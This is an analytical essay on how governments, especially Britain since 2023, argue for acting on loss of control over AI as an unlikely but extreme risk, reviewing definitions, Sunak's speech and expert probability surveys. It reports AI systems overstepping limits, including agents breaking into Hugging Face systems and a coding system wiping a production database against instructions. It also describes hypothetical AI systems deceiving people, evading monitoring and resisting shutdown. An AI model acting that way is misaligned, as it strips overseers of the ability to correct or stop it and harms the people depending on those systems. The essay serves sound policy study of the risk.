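# Loss of Control over Advanced AI as an Unlikely but Extreme Risk: How Governments Argue for Acting on It

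## What loss of control means and what makes a risk a tail risk

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system that continues to act in the world. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. Governments began to address it seriously in 2023. Since then several of them, most of all the British government, have described it as a risk that is unlikely, or of unknown probability, but so severe that the state should prepare for it.

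Whether that is a good argument depends heavily on how its terms are defined. When a government calls loss of control unlikely, it is often hard to tell which event it means and over what period.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most widely shared definition of loss of control: one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report synthesises research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries. It began at the request of the governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023, and was written under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts. The writers, not the governments, decided what went into it, and it recommends no policies. Part of its secretariat works at the UK AI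 Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In one test that year, AISI gave two models the separate tasks that a system would have to complete to copy itself onto new hardware.

In the 2026 wording, the second half of the definition covers cases where regaining control is possible but ruinously expensive. The 2025 edition's phrase, "no clear path to regaining control", left it unclear whether such cases counted.

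Other definitions also cover less severe cases. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), similarly refers to directing, constraining and stopping a system. The UN General Assembly set up this panel of 40 experts, and its first brief concerns an incident from the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. People stopped the agents. One could argue that control was lost for a time under the panel's definition, but it was not lost under the definition used by Bengio and colleagues unless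 stopping the agents was extremely costly.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting and reaching goals. On this view, people can lose some degree of control even to systems far below superintelligence, and have been doing so for a long time. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) found the term "loss of control" to be "poorly defined to date".

### Active and passive forms

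In active loss of control, the AI system works against human oversight by concealing what it is doing, evading monitoring or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes it, people hand important decisions to AI systems because their competitors do so or because they trust the results, and the decisions grow so complex or opaque that effective oversight stops being practical. For example, a ministry might let an AI system allocate its budget and, ten years later, employ nobody who could do the job or check it, even if the system had never disobeyed an instruction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes the two forms by whether the system undermines control or people do so by no longer exercising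 meaningful oversight.

Researchers have mostly studied the active form. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to it and discuss some of the passive form elsewhere, under human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues leave the passive form out of their review of the evidence. So an official who concludes from this literature that loss of control is unlikely can apply that conclusion, at most, to AI systems that resist people. The likelihood of the passive form, as in the ministry with nobody left to check the budget, could well be different.

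### Three degrees

The most careful attempt to sort cases by how bad they are comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions in governance documents. Only 12 of the 40 had enough detail for anyone to estimate what the outcome would cost. The authors then placed these 12 on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system and stopping whatever it has set in motion. (Switching off a system that has helped to release a virus does nothing about the virus.)

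Out of this came three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm, and people can stop it easily. A coding system wiped a company's entire production database although its user had told it to make no changes.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people finally pull the machines offline while the system resists removal.
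- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The standard example is human extinction, after which nobody is left to regain control of anything.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. That is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The upper line is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall between the two lines, and the other four end in extinction. Even the least costly scenario would cause about $30 billion of damage, more than twenty times the lower threshold, so Stix and colleagues conclude that deviation isn't really loss of control, though some instances may be early warnings of it.

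This method is rough, and the authors say that its boundaries are not exact. They also used a single dollar figure for both scales, so their graph could not show a disaster as both enormous and brief. The 12 published scenarios are ones that researchers found worth describing in detail, so they are decent evidence of how people use the phrase "loss of control" but no evidence of how often each degree of it would occur.

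Still, whether loss of control is unlikely depends on which of the three degrees is meant. The claim is false for deviation, which has already happened more than once, but may well be true for the strict degree. It is least clear what a speaker means by it for the bounded degree, and many of the arguments that make extinction look far-fetched don't apply there. It might be extraordinarily hard for any AI system to kill everyone, but much less hard for one to close a country's ports for a month. The chance of an event that is bounded *or worse* can never be smaller than the chance of a strict one, and it could be many times larger.

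People can also make this mistake in the other direction, by citing a deleted database as proof that humanity is losing control of AI when it is only evidence of deviation. Stix and colleagues worry that false alarms over minor failures could lead policymakers to dismiss serious cases.

### What a severe case would require

According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system could cause a loss of control only if it had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity.

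Experts do not agree on exactly which capabilities are needed for loss of control, or at what level. The report's list includes an AI system's ability to act autonomously on long plans, deceive people, infer what they believe and want, persuade them, evade or disable oversight, and copy itself so that it keeps running elsewhere. It also includes situational awareness, which is the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. A system would have to combine several of these capabilities over a long period, outside the laboratory, while people were trying to stop it.

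The propensity could come from a person who designs or instructs a system to escape control. The more common concern is misalignment, where the system behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot instead of to the coin, and during training the two behaviours had looked the same.

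The relevant features of the environment are how important the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system has for affecting the world, and what its operators have authorised it to do. A customer service chatbot has few such channels, while a system that can rent cloud computers and run its own code on them has many.

The three factors are unlikely to be independent, so their separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Companies have commercial reasons to give wider access to more capable systems, and Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are also more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each factor had a 1 in 10 chance of being present. If the factors were independent, all three would coincide once in 1,000 times. If the first raised the chance of each of the others to 1 in 2, they would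 coincide once in 40 times.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. In September Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in the Hugging Face breach. The two statements are compatible because each factor can vary in degree. All three can be present in an incident that people manage to halt, and a severe case would require at least some of them to a much greater degree. The panel's brief does not predict a severe case, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

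### Likelihood, severity and the tail

The *likelihood* of an event is the probability that it happens within a stated period. People often leave out the period, but it makes a large difference. An event with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about an 18 percent chance of happening at least once in twenty years, if the years are independent.

The likelihood of a risk is also easy to confuse with the strength of the evidence for it. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and called loss of control "weakly plausible" on that basis. They use the phrase to mean that some evidence points towards the risk but has serious limitations, and they state expressly that it does not mean a low probability. Weak evidence is compatible with a high probability as well as a low one.

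*Severity* is how bad the event would be if it happened, whatever its chance of happening. *Expected loss* joins the two. It is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its harm:

expected loss = probability × harm

A hazard with a 10 percent chance of killing 10 people has an expected loss of one death (0.1 × 10). A hazard with a 1 in a million chance of killing a million people has the same expected loss (0.000001 × 1,000,000).

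Governments still treat the two risks differently. Safety inspectors handle the first, and local hospitals can cope with its worst case. The second belongs to national emergency planning, because a million deaths would overwhelm the services meant to respond. The American thresholds of 2011 reflect the same distinction. A flood qualified as a national-level event if its direct economic losses exceeded $100 million. A river that causes $10 million of flood damage every year therefore stays below the threshold, while one that causes $200 million once in twenty years exceeds it, although both average $10 million a year.

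The two hazards also differ in how much an underestimated probability could change the expected loss. If the 10 percent is too low, the expected loss still cannot exceed 10 deaths, because the true probability cannot exceed 100 percent. If the 1 in a million is too low and the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss rises from one death to 1,000. Such an error is also hard to catch, because an event this rare leaves almost no record to check the estimate against.

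The second hazard is a *tail risk*, which means it is both improbable and very severe. The name comes from the shape of a graph that plots the probability of each possible outcome, from the mildest to the worst. For many hazards, the curve is high over the small harms and then falls into a long, thin tail. Tail risks lie at the far end of that tail.

*Deep uncertainty* is a different concept, though official documents often mention the two together. It means that informed people would not agree on any probability for an event. Two competent statisticians will arrive at much the same figure for road accidents because they have decades of records. Severe loss of control has no such record, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues accordingly describe it as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which does not mean that it is improbable.

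An official who says that loss of control is improbable claims to know roughly how likely it is. If officials instead say that the probability is unknown, they have not yet shown that loss of control is a tail risk. An unknown probability also makes it hard to estimate the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the harm. If a loss of control would kill a million people, and informed people's estimates of its probability run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the expected loss is somewhere between one death and 10,000. More careful arithmetic would not narrow that range, because it comes from the disagreement about probability.

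## The argument governments made in 2023, step by step

Rishi Sunak, the British Prime Minister at the time, called loss of control both "uncertain and unlikely" and argued that governments had to act on it anyway. He was speaking at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, six days before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) the argument takes up about seven sentences. The rest of the speech covers other dangers, new institutions and the benefits he expected from the technology. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

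1. Humanity could lose control of AI completely, though only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases".
2. If that happened, the consequences would be "incredibly serious".
3. Many of the biggest developers of AI themselves warn of it.
4. When a danger is this serious and the people building the technology warn of it, leaders are responsible for dealing with it.
5. So leaders must take the risk seriously and act.

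Sunak did not number these steps, and he combined the last two in one sentence. They are separate here because step 4 is a claim about what leaders owe the public. Someone could accept the earlier steps and still think that the companies should respond, or that nobody should.

### What each step adds

Step 1 establishes only that a narrow kind of loss of control is possible. Sunak spoke of humanity losing control "completely" through "super intelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, which is close to the strict degree of loss of control. When he called this risk unlikely, he said nothing about the chance of a bounded loss of control. He also did not specify a time period for his claim.

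The argument depends mostly on step 2. Sunak said the consequences would be grave "however uncertain and unlikely" the risks were, and he drew his conclusion without saying how likely they had to be. Taken literally, this means that any probability above zero is enough if the harm is great enough. That standard is too weak, because it would also justify creating a ministry for alien invasions, which nobody can rule out and which would be incredibly serious.

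Step 3, the appeal to expert warnings, keeps the argument from applying equally to an alien invasion. The people who build the most advanced AI systems know them best, and companies normally have reason to play down the dangers of their own products, so a warning from them is some evidence of danger. But the warning Sunak quoted is less specific than his argument. In it, hundreds of AI experts called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't mention loss of control or give a probability, and their warning would also cover extinction caused by terrorists who used an obedient AI system to design a virus. It is decent evidence that well-informed people fear something very bad from AI, but weaker evidence that they fear loss of control in particular.

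Sunak gave his reasons for step 4 elsewhere in the speech. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI in 2023 were the organisations developing it, and that they had incentives to compete to build the best models fastest. He also said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to keep people safe. These are good reasons for a government to check the companies' work, but they would apply just as well to a likely danger.

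Before drawing his conclusion, Sunak said that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk "right now" and that some experts think it will never happen. He had an obvious practical reason to add these caveats, even though they can seem to undermine his case. He had just quoted a warning about extinction in a speech that promised the public "peace of mind", and he said he did not want to be alarmist.

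The caveats also fit the argument. A person lying awake can do nothing about superintelligence, but a government can hire people to test AI models, so it can consistently ask the public to stay calm while it works on the risk. The words "right now" allow for the possibility that the risk is small today and will grow as AI systems improve, in which case governments have both time and reason to prepare.

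With his remark about sceptical experts, Sunak answered in advance the objection that experts disagree about the risk. His argument requires only that the sceptics might be wrong. This makes it hard to refute, which is a weakness as well as a strength. An expert who thinks the risk is tiny has not contradicted him, and it is difficult to say what evidence would have led him to withdraw his conclusion.

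### The papers published with the speech

The UK government published its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, to accompany the speech. Two of the papers discuss loss of control directly, and both state that they are not government policy. *Frontier AI* is a discussion paper written for the summit. The term "frontier AI" means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. The Government Office for Science produced the other paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, known as Annex A, drawing on more than 50 experts between April and September 2023.

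The discussion paper covers both the passive and the active form of loss of control. In the passive form, as production comes to depend on AI systems, it costs more and more to put people back in charge. Nobody has to intend this, and even people who see it happening may find it hard to stop. The officials compared this to climate change. In the active form, an AI system seeks control, which will be easier to get if people have already handed over a lot of it.

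The officials argued that the active form requires both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against resistance. Bengio and colleagues later set out similar conditions. The officials found early signs of relevant capabilities in the models of 2023. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model set up to favour one opinion, and they agreed with that opinion considerably more often in a survey afterwards. Other models could keep up coherent lies in simple deception games. No system could yet copy itself and survive independently online, and the officials judged that the capabilities of the time did not pose significant risks of this kind.

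Annex A addresses whether future AI could pose an existential risk, which it defines as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. The Government Office for Science concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule this out, but reported that many experts considered such an outcome very unlikely, with "few plausible routes" to it. An AI system would first have to gain some control over something with very large effects, such as weapons or the financial system, and then use that control while defeating people's attempts to stop it.

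The office nevertheless described three broad routes that other writers had proposed:

- A self-improving AI system pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or being switched off.
- One company gets so far ahead that many vital systems run on its model, and they fail in unexpected ways.
- People come to depend irreversibly on AI systems that they do not fully understand, and cannot contain the failures.

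Only the self-improvement route requires an AI system to resist its operators. The experts who saw few plausible routes to loss of control may have been thinking mainly of that one, though Annex A doesn't say so.

Sunak was more definite about probability than either paper. He himself said that complete loss of control was unlikely, whereas the officials attributed that view to "many experts". In the discussion paper, they immediately added that many other experts considered loss of control a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic. In Annex A, the officials themselves concluded only that nobody could rule out an existential threat, which is consistent with a chance of one in a billion or one in five. Sunak also described the danger more narrowly than they did. He mentioned only superintelligence, but people could hand over too much control to much less capable systems.

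Even the word "unlikely" is ambiguous here. Annex A includes the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to attach numbers to words. On it, "remote chance" means 0 to 5 percent, "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 percent and "unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent. According to the executive summary, many experts consider an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely". If that phrase followed the yardstick, it would mean at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or the collapse of society. The office was probably reporting the experts' opinion in ordinary language, since the main text calls the same likelihood "very low". But a reader can't be sure, because neither paper gives a figure for what those experts had in mind.

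Annex A also makes two points that are awkward for the speech. It warns that commercial incentives are highly likely to influence what AI companies say in public and in private, which affects how far anyone should rely on step 3. It also says that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient. The office reasoned that future risks will include more severe versions of present ones, so learning what works against today's harms also helps prepare for some of tomorrow's. This reasoning is fair for fraud or biased decisions, but less convincing for an AI system that resists being switched off, because the models of 2023 offered little practice in dealing with one.

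The discussion paper ends with a more modest version of Sunak's argument. It says that the risks need further research "regardless of likelihood", because they could cause significant harm and could make each other worse. This is easier to defend than a general duty to act, because a government can support research into whether loss of control is likely without already believing that it is.

### How the wording changed

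Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan went further than Sunak on the second day of the summit. As The Independent reported in *‘Terminator-style’ loss of control is biggest AI risk, Technology Secretary says*, she described loss of control as "much more hypothetical in nature" and said it was naturally the risk that concerned her most, because it would have the gravest ramifications.

Sunak had argued that an unlikely catastrophe deserves attention. Donelan ranked it first among her concerns, and the only reason she gave was its severity. A minister who ranked every risk by severity alone would put a conceivable extinction, however improbable, above a cyberattack that was almost certain to close hospitals next winter. Donelan may have assumed that the harm was large enough to outweigh any reasonable difference in probability. That could be right, but it is a claim about expected loss, so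 it needs at least a rough probability to support it. She was also talking about concern, which doesn't have to match how a department divides its budget.

When the interviewer brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines take over the world, Donelan said AI could lead to that, but there were "several stages before that". If so, people would have several chances to notice what was happening and stop it. That would make a takeover less likely and give governments something definite to watch for.

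Sunak also shortened his own argument. Asked about the same scenario as he arrived at the summit, he said that nobody could be certain, that AI might pose a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, and that leaders therefore had a responsibility to act. He again warned against alarmism, but in the reported remarks he did not call the risk unlikely. His closing speech that day, published as *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), also omits that claim. It lists losing control of AI completely among "the most extreme risks" without stating how likely that is.

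The international text had appeared the day before. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that substantial risks may arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it does not state how likely the harm is.

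The signatories did not cite the developers' warnings either. They were concerned because the capabilities of these models are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict. Governments could agree on that even if they disagreed completely about whether loss of control would ever happen, which probably made the declaration easier to sign. To state a probability, they would have had to settle a dispute that the experts had not settled.

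They also softened the conclusion. Sunak had said that leaders must act, but the declaration commits countries to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", with approaches that may differ according to national circumstances and law. A country that passed strict legislation and one that only funded research could both claim to be keeping to this commitment. The declaration also places a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the companies developing the most capable systems.

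In February 2025, sixteen months after Sunak's speech, the Labour Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, restated the argument without calling the risk unlikely. He was writing to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, to explain why the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. Most of the letter concerns people who misuse AI for weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Near the end, Kyle (2025) raised the possibility that risks might come "from the models themselves". He wrote that the full extent of these risks was not yet known, but that as Britain deployed AI across its economy and critical infrastructure, "we cannot afford to ignore them".

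Kyle argued from an unknown probability, whereas Sunak argued mostly from a low one. Kyle also replaced the developers' warnings with the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which addresses a weakness in step 3 because the report's writers were not speaking for companies that sell AI. He left the reader to infer how bad the outcome could be from the importance of the systems in which AI was being used. His conclusion is the most modest of all, since a government can avoid ignoring a risk by assigning a few people to study it. Part of the danger he described also depended on the government's own choices, because ministers were encouraging the deployment that would make a failure so harmful.

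### What the argument can justify

In his speech, Sunak described several measures as his way of taking the risk seriously. The government had already invested £100 million in a taskforce on AI safety. He announced that the government would set up the AI Safety Institute, and the taskforce then became that institute. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute exists to "minimise surprise", so that sudden leaps in what AI can do don't catch Britain or the rest of the world off guard.

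The next measure was the summit, which brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Sunak defended inviting China by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. Several governments and companies agreed there that governments would help test new models before release. Sunak also proposed a global expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The countries attending agreed to nominate experts, and this led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

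These measures mostly produce information or make it easier to share, and none of them legally stops a company from building anything. The focus on information suits the argument, because when people disagree about how likely a disaster is, it makes sense to start by finding out more. The burden of testing is small compared with the harm in question, and a government can end it if it proves useless. To justify testing, Sunak had only to assume further that the risk was not negligible and that the institute's findings could change what the government did next.

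But people at the same summit started from much the same premises and considered far stronger measures. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired a roundtable on loss of control. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), current models posed no existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would substantially escape human control, but there was not enough evidence to rule out such a threat. Participants then discussed greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, or potentially even a pause.

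The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions from other sessions that governments should, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe, and that AI used in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. The summit left these proposals for later meetings in South Korea and France.

Sunak's conclusion that leaders must act is consistent with both setting up an institute and pausing. To choose between them, a government needs some idea of how likely the disaster is, how much each measure would reduce that likelihood, and what downsides each would have, including any delay to AI's benefits. The speech provides none of this for loss of control. Two ministers could accept all five steps and still disagree about a pause, for example because one expected less careful developers to ignore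 it and take the lead. Teo's roundtable noted that the effect of restrictions would depend on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round them.

Sunak clearly declined to legislate early. In the speech he said this was because he favoured encouraging innovation by default, as a matter of principle, and because he did not see how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. At the close of the summit he added that legislation was too slow. Data Center Dynamics, in *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak*, quoted him as saying that the developers themselves were "constantly surprised" by what AI could do, so regulation had to wait for scientific evidence.

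Sunak argued that the government should act even though it did not know how likely the danger was, but that it could wait to legislate because it did not yet understand the technology. These positions are compatible if a bad law would do more damage, or be harder to undo, than a bad testing programme. That may well be true of detailed technical rules, but it is much less true of a law requiring companies to tell the government what they are doing, which would have helped the government gain the understanding Sunak said it lacked. Annex A, published with the speech, lists mandatory reporting of large training runs and required safety assessments among the possible safeguards.

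City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reports that, when asked about regulation after the speech, Sunak said the government would be better placed to choose the right action once it understood the risks, "if they manifest themselves". This is a sensible plan for minor failures, such as a deleted database, because people can study them and write a better rule. After a complete and permanent loss of control, nobody would be in a position to write one. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if some earlier sign gives enough warning, and Sunak was in effect relying on the new institute to find it.

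Sunak left open the possibility of laws later. *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (Guernsey Press, 2023) quotes him as saying at the closing press conference that "binding requirements will likely be necessary", based on evidence from the institute's testing. He said the government had the co-operation it needed from the companies "so far". In these remarks he did not say what test result, or what refusal to co-operate, would change his mind.

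Critics thought the government already knew enough to begin regulating. Kyle, then the opposition's science spokesman, told Sunak to back up his words with action and complained that there were still no concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), the lecturer Ana Valdivia argued that the summit's own roundtable summaries strongly pointed to the need for regulation. Sunak's government later moved some way towards the critics' position. Its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out a case for introducing targeted, binding requirements in the future for developers of highly capable general-purpose models.

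## Where the low probability comes from

Sunak gave no figure when he called a complete loss of control unlikely. In British intelligence assessments the word means a 25 to 35 percent chance, and he almost certainly meant far less than that. The published estimates he could have drawn on differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and hardly any of them are about loss of control itself.

The percentages come from the Probability Yardstick, a scale kept by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for the government's intelligence analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists seven bands, with gaps between them:

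| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Under PHIA's common standards, analysts should use this scale and explain any other wording. The standards do not apply to ministers, who in 2023 used terms that are not on the scale, such as Sunak's "most unlikely" and Donelan's "hypothetical". They did so although the government had printed the scale in Annex A.

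The scale would not have helped them much anyway, because its lowest band runs from just above zero to 5 percent, and most of the differences that matter for a tail risk fall inside that band. If an event would kill a million people, its expected loss is 50,000 deaths at a probability of 5 percent and one death at a probability of 1 in a million. An analyst would call both probabilities a "remote chance".

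Analysts must also separately rate their confidence in an estimate as high, moderate or low, based on how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They can therefore report a remote chance with low confidence, so the reader knows that the estimate could easily change. Sunak's phrase "uncertain and unlikely" comes close to making both judgements, but a listener could just as easily take "uncertain" as a weaker way of saying "unlikely".

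### What AI researchers answer

The most quoted numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a time frame.

In October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, 2,778 researchers took part in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Their median answer to this question was 5 percent. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that the median in that round had risen to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. According to the survey figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents gave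 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. The high answers pull the mean well above the median.

If a government regarded every respondent as equally likely to be right, it would have to calculate the expected loss by multiplying the harm by the mean of 18 percent, even though most respondents gave a lower figure.

The event in the question differs from loss of control. It would include a dictator permanently disempowering humanity with AI systems that obey him perfectly, but not an AI system shutting a country's ports for a month, which would be a bounded loss of control.

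AI Impacts has also asked some respondents the narrower question of how likely human inability to control future AI systems is to cause the same outcome. In 2023 their median answer was 10 percent, twice the median for the general question. Extinction or disempowerment through lost control is only one of the outcomes the general question covers, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the change of wording moved the median as much as fourteen months of AI progress did between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

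*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey round, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more, depending on how AI Impacts asked the question.

The wording of a question also affects forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In the 2024 round, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the date moved to 2098. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, and Portfolio notes that the people who ran the survey don't know the reason either.

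The survey result also depends on who replied. AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If researchers who worry about AI were more willing to reply, the result is too high. But AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it sampled. Some of those staff give high numbers. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former company employees, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about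 half. However, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* points out that Palisade found these people through its own contacts, and that people with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object instead that asking about extinction in this way itself promotes the idea. Their objection has some merit. When other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* likewise describes researchers' concerns as mostly more immediate and social. Even in AI Impacts' survey, 83 percent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI-generated misinformation,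 compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

These results don't refute the 10 percent figure, since a person can think a catastrophe has a 1 in 10 chance and still name fraud as what worries them at work. AI Impacts maintains in its *FAQ* on the survey's method that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the method is. Still, the number looks more like an answer researchers form when asked than a settled belief.

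Language models produce similar estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that put AI Impacts' question to 241 models. The median estimate was 10 percent, and nine in ten estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower spread than among the researchers. These estimates probably add no independent evidence, since the models were trained on text in which people discuss this risk and quote figures for it.

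### What forecasters answer

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that gave participants much longer to think. AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events, argued for months and had to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Both groups could earn money by persuading others.

The experts' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. Both count as a "remote chance" on the yardstick, though the first is about eight times the second. Estimates also varied within each group. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. Months of argument changed few minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

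The institute later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts against what had happened and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6 percent. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure for extinction, but not a strong one, because people who did better on the short-term questions did not hold noticeably different views about the long-term risk. Also, a forecaster who underestimated how soon AI would improve at mathematics may still be right that it won't cause human extinction.

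The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer panel's forecasts of less extreme events, made in May and June 2026. One is an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The forecasters answered once for a world in which AI stays a capable assistant and once for a world in which, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. They also forecast a much smaller harmful event, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

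*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings, see the group's answers and can then revise their own. The 272 experts rated 24 risks for the period to 2030, each judging only those within their expertise. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the study's estimate for catastrophic harm over five years if nobody introduces further safeguards.

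| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% |
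| AI experts, 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts, 2026 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | 10% |

Three of these estimates are 10 percent, but each concerns a different event, so "experts say 10 percent" could refer to the end of humanity or a very expensive cyberattack. Such a round number also looks a little like a guess. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent was not an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

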